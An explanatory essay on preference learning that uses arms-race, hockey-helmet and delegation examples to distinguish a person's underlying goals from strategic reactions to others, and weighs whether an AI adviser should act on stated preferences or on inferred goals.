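# Separating a person's underlying goals from their strategic reactions to other agents

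## How a stated preference can be a reaction to other people

In preference learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses people's choices, ratings or statements to estimate what they want. Developers rely on it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a pleasant drive home. The usual methods treat a choice as evidence that the person likes what they chose, which is often reasonable. For example, someone who picks the clearer of two explanations probably likes clear explanations.

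People can also choose things because of what other people are doing. A parent may list their second-choice school first on an application form because their favourite has too many applicants. A government may ask for weapons because its neighbour has them. It helps to separate a goal, which is something a person wants for its own sake, from a reaction, which is a choice or stated preference based on what others do or seem likely to do. An AI that learns from the parent's form could act on the stated ranking, or it could try to work out the parent's underlying goal and serve that. Which it should do is open to dispute, partly because it is unclear how often anyone can work out the goal.

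### Three people who all say "arm"

Suppose an AI adviser asks a country's representative whether the country should arm or disarm. The rival across the border has weapons, and the representative says "arm".

That answer fits several goals. Write each outcome with the person's action first and the rival's second, so that arm/disarm means the person arms and the rival does not. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes more, and it is the standard way of writing a goal down. (In machine learning the usual name is a reward function, which scores states or actions.)

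A security seeker wants peace and fears being unarmed against an armed rival. With the person's own choice listed first, disarm/disarm is worth 3 to them, arm/disarm 2, arm/arm 1 and disarm/arm 0. An advantage seeker has the same values except that arm/disarm is worth 4, so holding the only weapons beats mutual peace. A lover of arms gets 1 for arming and 0 for disarming, whatever the rival does.

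| Person | Against an armed rival | Against a disarmed rival | Vote on a treaty under which both disarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | Arms | Disarms | Yes |
| Advantage seeker | Arms | Arms | Yes |
| Lover of arms | Arms | Arms | No |

Each entry comes from comparing two numbers. Against an armed rival, all three people get 1 for arming and 0 for disarming, so they all say "arm" for the same numerical reason. Against a disarmed rival, the security seeker gets 3 for disarming and 2 for arming, while the advantage seeker gets 3 for disarming and 4 for arming. The treaty vote compares both sides disarming with the present situation, in which both are armed, assuming the treaty binds both sides. The security seeker and the advantage seeker each get 3 if both sides disarm and 1 if both stay armed, while the lover of arms gets 0 if both disarm and 1 if both stay armed. The answers about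 a disarmed rival and the treaty votes together distinguish all three people, but neither does so alone.

The advantage seeker arms regardless of what the rival does, which looks like a fixed taste for weapons, but would disarm if the rival did too. So steady behaviour is weak evidence of a goal. The advantage seeker wants weapons for their effect on the balance between the two countries, and a treaty offers a better balance than the present one.

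All three people have counterparts in the study of international politics. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the security seeker's ranking as the international version of the stag hunt, Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag together but any of them may run off after a rabbit. The advantage seeker's ranking is that of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if neither defects than if both do. The lover of arms resembles the states Jervis mentions in which a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves.

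A document can easily leave out the comparison that would show whether a stated preference is a reaction to someone else. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a lot of money and end up where they started. The memorandum recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Someone with only this document would know that the army wanted a railway, but not whether it would have preferred that neither side build one.

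### Beliefs, best responses and equilibria

So far the person knows what the rival has done, but people usually have to guess what others will do. This guess is called their belief. A best response is the action that best serves a person's goal, given what the others do. If the person is unsure what the others will do, it is the action with the highest average utility under the person's belief.

Let p be the probability the person assigns to the rival arming. For the security seeker, arming is worth 2 − p on average and disarming is worth 3 − 3p, so arming is better whenever p is above one half. A security seeker who puts the chance at 60% says "arm". If a reassuring intelligence report lowers that estimate to 40%, the same person says "disarm", even though their goal hasn't changed. For the advantage seeker, arming is worth 4 − 3p and disarming is worth 3 − 3p. Arming is better by 1 at every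 value of p, so no report about the rival's plans would change the answer.

A person's belief about others can also be wrong, and the person may then ask for something that works against their own goal. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, argued that this described the nuclear arms race better than the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers had long used to model it. Using survey data from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, Plous proposed a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides see different payoffs and neither sees them accurately. Each side wants security and would most like mutual disarmament, but believes that the other seeks advantage and would rather be the only one armed. The Soviet evidence is indirect, so the claim about the actual superpowers is less certain than the general point that a stated preference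 for arming may reflect a person's beliefs about a rival more than the person's own goals.

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own action. Two security seekers have two such equilibria, one where both disarm and one where both arm. In the armed equilibrium, each says "arm" and is right given what the other is doing, but each gets a payoff of 1 when 3 was available. Two advantage seekers have only the armed equilibrium, so an observer who sees two armed countries could be looking at either pair.

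The same thing happens on a smaller scale in sport. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, opens with a 1969 *Newsweek* story published after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. One player told the magazine that going without a helmet was foolish, and that he did it "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey vowed to start wearing a helmet regardless of what anyone said, but Schelling reports that he does not wear one. According to Taipei Times (2005), players who were free to choose always skated without helmets, yet almost always favoured a helmet rule when they voted in secret.

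An AI that learned only from what players wore on the ice would conclude that they disliked helmets, and it might be right about some of them. The players in *Newsweek* gave several reasons for not wearing one, including fear of being at a disadvantage and fear of ridicule, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull named vanity. A player who went bareheaded only because he preferred how it looked would resemble the lover of arms and would vote against the rule.

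People also make mistakes, and a realistic model has to allow for them. A quantal response is a noisy version of the best response, in which people choose better actions more often but not always. The common formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect best response. When every player responds in this noisy way to everyone else's noisy play, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) explains that this approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears.

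In the arms example, the rate of mistakes does not reveal people's goals when the rival is armed, because all three people have equally strong reasons to arm. Arming beats disarming by 1 for each of them, so with β = 1 each arms about 73% of the time. The security seeker's figure falls to about 27% only when the rival disarms.

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Here the quantity is the utility function, and a million observations against an armed rival would not rule out any of the three candidates. All three belong to the feasible set, the set of utility functions consistent with the observed behaviour, and more data of the same kind cannot shrink it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that this limit can hold for a learner who only ever sees responses to one fixed strategy. Data of a different kind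 can help, since seeing the person face a disarmed rival would pick out the security seeker, but no amount of play of this game separates the advantage seeker from the lover of arms.

### How an AI learns preferences, and what it leaves out

The best-known method of learning from ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models into usable assistants. Lambert (2025) describes the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions and have it write two or more answers to the same prompt. People compare the answers and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher, and the developers train the first model to write answers that earn high scores. They usually link scores to choices with the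 Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each option has a hidden strength and that people's comparisons reflect these strengths with some noise. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). This chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer won.

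Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a record of someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, computes how someone with that reward would act, and adjusts the function until the computed behaviour matches the record. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method in a real setting. Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. An earlier model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in trips held back for testing. In both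 cases, the routes people choose depend partly on the traffic other drivers create. Congestion data allows a model to attribute a detour to a jam on the main road rather than to a preference for side streets.

Both methods usually treat a choice as a direct sign of liking. This habit comes from revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that what people choose shows what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that many AI systems likewise derive preferences from choices "in a more or less direct manner", allowing only for noise, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF to the same theory. The noise formula in these systems is the quantal response formula applied to a single chooser with no other agents to respond to. The habit is also practical, because records of choices seldom include what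 the chooser believed about anyone else, and a method that doesn't need those beliefs can use all of the records.

Suppose the person in the arms example is a rater who compares an answer that recommends arming with one that recommends disarming, and prefers the first 73% of the time. Under the direct reading, the reward model learns a gap of 1 between them. If disarming is set at 0, arming scores 1 whatever the rival does. This is exactly the utility function of the person who loves arms, but the model assigns it to all three people, including the security seeker, who would be delighted to see the weapons scrapped. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so in principle it could learn that the rating depends on the rival's weapons. But it would need prompts in which the rival has none, and people who live beside an armed rival may never write one.

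Villin and Dimitrakakis call it "dangerously simplistic" to assume that actions directly reflect a person's own rewards, since the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate others. One solution is to give the AI a better model of how people choose, which includes their beliefs and rivals. But that model could also be wrong, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of how people choose almost always leads to a wrong reward function. This result gives only weak support for reading rewards directly from actions, because doing so also relies on a model, one that assumes other people don't affect the choice. That assumption is close enough to true when a rater is judging which of two recipes is easier to follow.

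### Whom people react to

In the arms example, the other agent is a rival outside the conversation whose actions change what the person's own action achieves. An AI adviser can take the rival's weapons into account but normally has no power over them.

In a vote or a market, the rule that combines everyone's reports can also give each person a reason to misreport. Suppose two raters score how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer takes the average. A rater who wants a 6 and expects the other to say 4 should say 8. The 8 is a reaction to the other rater's expected score, and an AI that took it at face value would wrongly infer that the rater wanted a very cautious chatbot. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies this problem in RLHF, where a rater may gain by answering as if they had different preferences, given the data that the other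 raters supply. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting in this way. The parent with the school application has a similar reason to misreport, as does a bidder who offers less than an item is worth because they expect little competition.

Third, people may react to the learning AI itself, as when a viewer skips a video they like so that the recommender won't show them many more like it. The developer has far more control over this case than over a foreign army, because people are reacting to the developer's own product. A developer who runs the vote can also change the voting rule.

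The designer of an adviser for the person who says "arm" has four options. The adviser can act on the stated preference and help the country arm, on the grounds that the person knows the situation and the adviser may misjudge the goal. It can infer the goal and work out a new response. If the person wants security, the adviser would look for a treaty, and would stop calling for weapons once the rival had disarmed. It can treat some reactions as goals in themselves, because a person may want to stand up to a rival or return a kindness for its own sake. Or the designer can change how the adviser asks about preferences, by including the treaty as well as the weapons or by choosing a procedure that gives people less reason to misreport.

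## The case for acting on the preference as expressed

The simplest adviser helps the country arm because its representative said "arm". Most preference learning works like this, but there are better arguments for it than convenience. Some economists and philosophers deny that there is any goal behind the choice. Others accept that there is one but doubt that an assistant needs to find it, or that the assistant would do better than the person by acting on that goal. And a country with a reputation for hitting back might lose the benefit of that reputation if its adviser stopped to work out whether hitting back was worthwhile.

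### Is there a goal behind the choice?

The game theorist Ken Binmore holds that the payoffs in a game are a record of choices. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) quotes his procedure for assigning them. Adam and Eve play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can choose Dove or Hawk. Two Doves get 3 each, two Hawks get 2 each, and when a Hawk faces a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 1. To fill in Adam's numbers, we ask what he would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If he would choose Hawk, we write a larger number for Hawk against Dove than for Dove against Dove. We then ask what he would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Hawk, and fill in the other two numbers the same way. Since the numbers come after the choices, Binmore calls it "nonsense" to say that Adam picks Hawk because its utility is greater.

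If this is right, "wanting security" is only a summary of what the representative picks. Any underlying goal that an adviser found behind the answer "arm" would be the adviser's own invention.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to rid economics of utility because most economists thought nobody could measure it. In 1950 Houthakker showed that conditions on choices alone could reproduce everything the usual theory of preferences implied about consumer demand. Economists now fit a utility function to choices people made in one setting and use it to predict their choices in another, which also fairly describes preference learning. Lehtinen doesn't object to that practice. The dispute is over whether choices can define what a person prefers or are only evidence of it.

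Hausman (2000) argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. The main objection, in passages quoted in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* (Berneman, 2016), is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. An investor who buys one stock rather than another probably wants higher returns, but we can infer this from the purchase only if we know which stock the investor expected to do better. Any choice is consistent with any preference, given suitable beliefs. The security seeker, for instance, changed their answer when an intelligence report changed their estimate of the rival.

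Hausman grants that an observer who knows a person's beliefs can infer their preferences from their choices. But this is ordinary psychology and does not support the claim that choices define preferences. Berneman thinks Hausman grants too much, since an investor whose beliefs we know can still buy the wrong fund by mistake or in a moment of emotion.

Checking that someone's choices are consistent doesn't solve the problem. Lehtinen imagines a man who loathes milk but drinks two glasses with Bedouin hosts because he has heard that drinking fewer is very rude. On a later visit he can manage only one. If the options are described as "milk" and "no milk", his choices are consistent and suggest that he likes milk. Back home in Germany, he always refuses it. An assistant that had seen him only with his hosts would add milk to his shopping list unless it knew about the etiquette.

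Games add a further difficulty because the outcome of a player's strategy also depends on what the other player does. In Lehtinen's example, player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 sees the move and then picks one of two outcomes.

| Player 1's move | Outcome player 2 can pick | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 2 | 4 |
| Left | D | 0 | 3 |
| Right | B | 3 | 2 |
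| Right | C | 0 | 3 |

Player 2 would pick A after a move left and C after a move right. Player 1 therefore goes left and gets 2 instead of 0. Player 1 likes B best, but an observer who read the move as a preference between outcomes would conclude that player 1 prefers A to B. The observer also never sees what follows a move right, because player 1 never makes that move in equilibrium. Lehtinen concludes that choices in a game cannot define that game's payoffs, because players never choose among all the outcomes and observers see only equilibrium play.

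Lehtinen also retells Hausman's example of Darcy deciding whether to propose to Elizabeth. Silence is worth 2 to each of them. An accepted proposal is worth 3 to Darcy and 1 to Elizabeth, and a refused one is worth 1 to Darcy and 3 to Elizabeth. Elizabeth would refuse, so Darcy says nothing, and someone who judged him by his choice would conclude that he prefers to stay single. Darcy could never show through his choices that he prefers acceptance to refusal, because Elizabeth is the one who chooses between them.

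A defender of Binmore can answer that payoffs describe what the players would choose if someone offered them the outcomes directly. Lehtinen accepts this reading but points out that nobody makes these choices while playing, so an observer can't use them to find out what the players prefer. And if hypothetical choices between outcomes count, then so does the choice between both players playing Dove and both playing Hawk, where Adam would choose Dove for both. The treaty vote in the arms example makes the same comparison. Accepting hypothetical choices therefore means accepting the evidence that distinguishes a player's goal from a reaction to the other player.

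Beck replies to several philosophers who have recently revived the view that preferences are just patterns in choice. One of them, Johanna Thoma, describes a person who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. To represent this as one consistent preference, an economist needs options as finely described as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma argues that people seldom form attitudes that detailed, so it is better to treat the preferences in economic models as patterns in behaviour.

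Beck asks us to imagine an observer who sees this person only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice the observer has seen. It summarizes those choices adequately but misrepresents what produces them, and it will fail on the morning of the next meeting. An AI that has only ever watched a country beside an armed rival is in the same position.

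Thoma's version of the view takes beliefs into account. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream hasn't shown a taste for wasabi, so Thoma would describe options as the person sees them and would include any feature that changes the choice. "Arm against an armed rival" and "arm against a disarmed rival" are then different options, and we can't infer a preference about the second from a preference for the first. So even this version, which denies that there is a goal behind the choice, doesn't justify an adviser that keeps buying missiles after the rival has scrapped its own. It does justify learning more about what the person would do in different circumstances.

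### Learning what someone is trying to do

Even if people do have goals, an assistant may not need to know the deepest ones. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a distinction drawn by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep acting on it after the person dies or to rebuild a civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. In narrow value learning, it learns what the person is trying to do now, such as arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fix a bug without introducing new ones.

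The ambitious version is very hard, and it is unclear how to solve it even with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and Christiano doubts that there is a single "what I want" in many such cases. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) also asks how a system could learn final values at all, since judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard.

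A narrow assistant avoids most of this. Christiano's examples of clear instrumental aims, which people want because they help with other things, include gaining resources and keeping effective control of one's AI systems. Similarly, a government can know that it wants to avoid invasion without having a theory of the good life. An AI could pursue aims like these ingeniously and leave its users to decide what they ultimately value.

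But a narrow aim can still go beyond what someone literally asks for. Christiano's assistant is told to book Tuesday, and learns that the user wants to avoid inconveniencing people. Likewise, a country may order missiles to repel an attack, and want to repel an attack to be safe from its neighbour. Being safe from its neighbour is still a narrow aim, and a treaty may serve it better than missiles. So Christiano's argument is a good reason not to pursue ultimate values, but it gives little support for stopping at the country's stated preference to arm.

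Instrumental aims also go out of date. The security seeker's wish for weapons lasts only as long as the danger, and an assistant that stored it as a fixed aim would miss the change. Christiano answers that an AI can keep gathering data and asking its users as circumstances change. That works if the AI asks in time and the user knows about the change when answering.

Christiano also concedes that the narrow approach may not be enough in the long run, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better plans than any human could, and people will want to use them. He suggests two ways the approach might still achieve a lot. People with good assistants could form very sophisticated plans themselves, and an AI might learn enough about how a person deliberates to remove mistakes from the process without knowing what the person would conclude.

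### Who knows the rival better?

The representative may have dealt with the government across the border for twenty years, while the adviser has only read the public reports. A security seeker's answer depends on what they expect the rival to do, so an answer of "arm" is also evidence about the rival.

Suppose the adviser correctly works out that the representative wants security, but recommends disarming because it estimates from the public reports that the rival has only a 40% chance of arming. If the representative puts the chance at 60% and is right, disarming is worth 1.2 on average and arming is worth 1.4. The adviser understood the goal, but its advice leaves the representative worse off because it used a less accurate estimate of what the rival would do.

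An adviser may also misunderstand the outcomes. Lehtinen notes that working out someone's preferences requires the modeller to describe the consequences as that person does. This is easy with an umbrella, which is worth more on a wet day than on a dry one. It is harder when the person cares whether an outcome came about through someone else's uncooperative move. A negotiator might welcome a border agreement that the rival offered freely but resent the same agreement if the rival had extracted it with threats. An adviser that looked only at the text of the agreement would get the negotiator's response wrong when the rival's conduct changed.

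Another objection is that this would be paternalism, which means overriding people's wishes for their own good. The adviser would be overriding a government that has to answer to its own citizens and live with the result, and doing so might not benefit the government. Suppose the rival has disarmed and the adviser, taking the government for a security seeker, disarms as well. Compared with arming, the government gains 1 if the adviser is right and loses 1 if the government is really an advantage seeker or a lover of arms. The adviser therefore has to be more than 50% sure that the government is a security seeker, and the government's past choices against an armed rival can't make the adviser any surer.

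People with long experience of a rival can still be badly wrong about it, as both sides are in Plous's perceptual dilemma. Twenty years of dealing with a government they distrust may only strengthen that distrust.

The adviser can deal with this without overriding anyone, by showing the representative the evidence and asking again. Christiano allows a narrow assistant to correct errors that the person would recognise as errors, and an out-of-date belief about the rival's weapons should usually qualify. If the representative looks at the evidence and still says "arm", the adviser has learned something about either the rival or the goal. The argument from local knowledge is therefore strong against an adviser that quietly acts on its own estimates, but much weaker against one that tries to infer the goal so that it knows which facts to bring up.

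### When the reaction is a threat

An adviser could do harm by working out a new response, even if it knew the goal and understood the rival perfectly. Suppose a country might be attacked. Its payoff is 5 if there is no attack, 2 if it is attacked and yields, and 1 if it is attacked and retaliates. The rival gains by attacking if the country yields and loses if the country retaliates. The representative has always said that the country would retaliate.

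An adviser that waits for the attack and then picks the best response will yield, since yielding gives the country 2 and retaliating gives it 1. A rival that can predict this will attack, and the country gets 2. An adviser that keeps the representative's stance would retaliate, so a rival that expects retaliation does not attack, and the country gets 5. The first adviser makes the better choice once the attack has happened, but the country ends up with 3 less because the rival can predict that choice.

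The threat doesn't have to work every time. Suppose an attack is certain without the threat, and let d be the probability that the threat prevents it. Keeping the stance is then worth 5d + 1 × (1 − d), or 1 + 4d, on average, which is more than the 2 from yielding whenever d is above one quarter.

Economists study this as strategic delegation, in which someone hands a decision to an agent with different preferences because of the effect on other people. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, gives a business example with the same order of payoffs. Firm A is deciding whether to enter a market that firm B has to itself, and entry pays only if B doesn't fight. If A enters, B makes more money by accommodating it than by fighting, but B does best if A stays out. If B's managers care about something besides profit and would fight anyway, A has reason to stay out, and B earns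 more than it would if they cared only about profit. Vickers opens with a passage from Schelling about using thugs to collect extortion money and giving authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows.

Which kind of agent is useful depends on the game. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out how competing owners would pay their managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, owners pay managers more for extra production than it adds to profit, which makes the managers more aggressive. When firms sell differing products and compete on price, owners pay managers less for extra production than it adds to profit. An owner who copied the aggressive incentives from the first kind of market into the second would distort the manager's incentives in the wrong direction.

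Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, proved a much more general result. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of distortion benefits the player. Let x be the player's action, y the rival's action, Π the player's true payoff and τ the size of the distortion. As τ changes, the true payoff changes at the rate

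dΠ/dτ = (∂Π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂Π/∂y)(dy/dτ).

The first term is the effect of the player's own change in behaviour. It is zero at τ = 0, because an undistorted player has already chosen the best x, and a small move away from a maximum barely lowers the payoff. The second term is the effect of the rival's response, and it is almost never zero. A small distortion in one direction or the other therefore raises the player's payoff.

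One of their examples can be shown with two firms. Each firm's profit per unit is 10 minus its own output minus half the other firm's output. A manager with a bias of τ overestimates the profit on each unit by τ, and the other firm can see this.

| Firm 1's bias | Firm 2's bias | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.27 | 3.93 | 16.07 |
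| 2 | 0 | 5.07 | 3.73 | 15.54 |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 4.21 | 4.21 | 15.51 |

A small bias helps firm 1 because firm 2 cuts its output in response, but a large bias hurts firm 1. In the last row, neither firm can gain by changing only its own bias, and both earn less than two unbiased firms would. If each firm had an AI that faithfully copied its manager, both firms would still earn less.

The theorem applies to games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as output levels. It doesn't cover a choice between yielding and retaliating, so it doesn't support the deterrence example. It also assumes that players can see one another's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues show in one example that distortions can survive when players see these preferences imperfectly, but they cite other models in which undistorted goals are stable if preferences are completely hidden. In their survey *Evolutionary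 Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) similarly conclude that evolution seems to favour plain material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed.

This gives an adviser some reason to be careful with a reaction that looks irrational, since it may have lasted because it benefits the person. But the theorem shows only that some distortion helps, and a particular person's temper could easily be too strong or push them in the wrong direction.

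### Committing on purpose

An AI that knows the goal can also see that a threat would help. Before any attack, it can compare yielding, worth 2, with a policy of retaliating that deters the rival, worth 5, and bind itself to retaliating. The adviser that yielded erred by deciding only after the attack. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits a player to a strategy, and mentions lawyers and sports agents as everyday examples of agents used strategically. An AI with locked instructions could also commit a player to a strategy.

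It could also find a better commitment than the one it inherited. In the arms example, it could commit to matching the rival's choice. A rival that believed this would get 1 from arming and 3 from disarming, so it would disarm whether it was a security seeker or an advantage seeker. An adviser that only copied the word "arm" would never offer this commitment.

However, other people have to be able to see the commitment. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract outsiders can't see doesn't commit an agent if everyone knows both that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract solves the ordinary problems between them. Katz expects that these conditions will usually fail, in which case terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent.

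Coughlan and Wernerfelt (1989) argue in *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* that the strategic benefit of delegation disappears unless the parties can guarantee that they have no secret agreements, and that such guarantees are almost impossible to maintain. A rival who reads an AI's published instruction to retaliate might still suspect that the AI has a private instruction to yield.

The same difficulty affects an adviser that copies the representative, since a threat can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. Copying still has an advantage, because the rival may know the representative's temper from years of experience, and may more easily believe a threat from a machine that can't recalculate than from one that could but has promised not to. This is a good reason to leave a well-known deterrent in place until the AI can replace it with something equally visible. It doesn't apply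 to reactions in general, since some, such as a parent listing a second-choice school first, don't deter anyone.

### When copying loses nothing

Let a be the person's action, s the other agents' behaviour in the data, and U the person's goal. If a was a best response to s, then U(a, s) is at least as large as U(b, s) for every other available action b. Now suppose an AI copies a when the others are behaving in some way s′. The loss from copying is the largest value of U(b, s′) over all available actions b, including a, minus U(a, s′). If s′ is the same as s, this loss is zero whatever U is, so the AI doesn't need to know the goal.

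The behaviour s has to include how the others respond to the AI. A rival that feared the general but attacks once an AI takes command has changed its behaviour, even if its army is the same size. The person's action must also have been a best response, because an AI that copies the person will repeat any mistakes. With β = 1, a security seeker facing an armed rival makes the worse choice about 27% of the time. A perfect copy would lose 0.27 on average compared with always arming, though it would do no worse than the person did. The comparison also covers only what the person could do alone. Two armed security seekers lose nothing by this measure, even though both would gain from a treaty.

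When the others change their behavior, whether copying loses anything depends on the person's goal. If a rival has just disarmed, an AI that keeps arming loses 1 for the security seeker and nothing for the other two people. An adviser that doesn't know the goal can therefore be sure that copying loses nothing only if the others behave at deployment as they did in the data.

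## The case for inferring the goal and working out a new response

Someone who wants security may ask for weapons because a rival is armed. Copying that request works only until the rival disarms, because the request was a reaction to particular circumstances. A person's underlying goal can still guide choices when circumstances change, even to ones that nobody has faced before.

### Why goals carry over

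People care about many more things than they ever get to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run from one, but anyone who knows that a person values their health can predict how that person would feel about the scorpion.

This works because people value many things for their effects. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and she thinks a vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 30% to 10%. The vaccine is then worth (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.3) = 2 to her, although the injection itself is worth nothing. If the flu died out, both risks would fall to zero and the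 vaccine would be worth nothing, but an AI that had recorded only that Miriam likes vaccines would keep booking appointments.

Knowing the goal also helps with options that don't appear in the data. For example, years of data on a country arming beside an armed rival contain nothing about treaties, but the security seeker's utility function covers them because it assigns a value to mutual disarmament as well as to the current stand-off.

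An adviser that acts on people's strategic reactions rather than their underlying goals may also keep them in an outcome that none of them wants. If two countries want only security and each has an AI adviser that helps it arm on request, each country's weapons give the other a reason to keep asking for more.

Inferring the goal isn't enough. An adviser that knows its country wants security, but takes the rival's weapons as fixed, will still recommend arming. The adviser also has to look for an arrangement that changes both countries' choices together.

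The economist John Harsanyi illustrates the difference with a ballot in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. A thousand people strongly favour a measure, about 800 opponents will vote against it, and voting is a minor nuisance. If each supporter votes only when their own vote would be decisive, each will turn out only if they expect exactly 800 other supporters to vote. That is very unlikely, so most stay at home and the measure fails. If the supporters instead choose one rule for all of them to follow, they all vote and the measure passes. Harsanyi's voters want the same thing and can rely on one another to follow the rule, but two armed countries would need something firmer, such as a binding treaty or a commitment that each can see.

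### What people would want if they knew more

Harsanyi also distinguishes between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thinks morality should count the true ones. The person's own wants are still the final test of what is good for them, a principle Harsanyi calls preference autonomy.

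Harsanyi's distinction between manifest and true preferences differs from the distinction between reactions and goals. A security seeker that asks for weapons because it wrongly believes its neighbour is arming has a manifest preference for arming and a true preference for disarming. But if the neighbour really is arming, a well-informed and careful security seeker will ask for weapons too. Its preference for arming is then true in Harsanyi's sense, yet it is still a reaction and will end when the neighbour disarms. An adviser that corrected every factual mistake would still need to know the security seeker's goal to decide what to do next.

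De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke who does so only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. Harsanyi would answer that the smoker's true preference is not to smoke. However, he was defining what counts as good for society, which doesn't settle what an assistant should do when someone still asks for a cigarette.

Harsanyi also argues that people value choosing freely. If the best option is worth W₁, another is worth W₂, and free choice itself is worth V, then the other option is equally permissible if W₂ + V is at least W₁. Harsanyi uses this to defend people who read a novel when they could be helping the poor, but the same calculation applies to an adviser that overrides someone. A security seeker that arms against a disarmed rival loses 1. If its government values the freedom to decide at more than 1, overriding the decision leaves the government worse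 off, even when the adviser is right about everything else. Explaining the facts and proposing an alternative leaves the government free to decide.

Some preferences would not deserve help even if the person would still hold them when fully informed. Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from those society should promote. So an adviser that correctly works out what someone wants may still have good reason not to help them get it.

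### Positions and interests

Negotiators draw a similar distinction. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury separate a position, which is what someone demands, from the interests behind the demand. One of their examples is the dispute over the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had occupied in 1967. Egypt demanded all of it back and Israel insisted on keeping some, so no border would satisfy both. But Israel's interest was security, since it didn't want Egyptian tanks on its border, and Egypt's was sovereignty over its own land. The two countries agreed that Egypt would get the whole peninsula back and keep large parts of it demilitarised.

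People often miss agreements like this because they misjudge what the other side wants. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who judged the other side's interests more accurately got better results. Many learned that joint gains were possible, mostly in the first few minutes, but a substantial number never noticed interests that were fully compatible and settled for worse deals.

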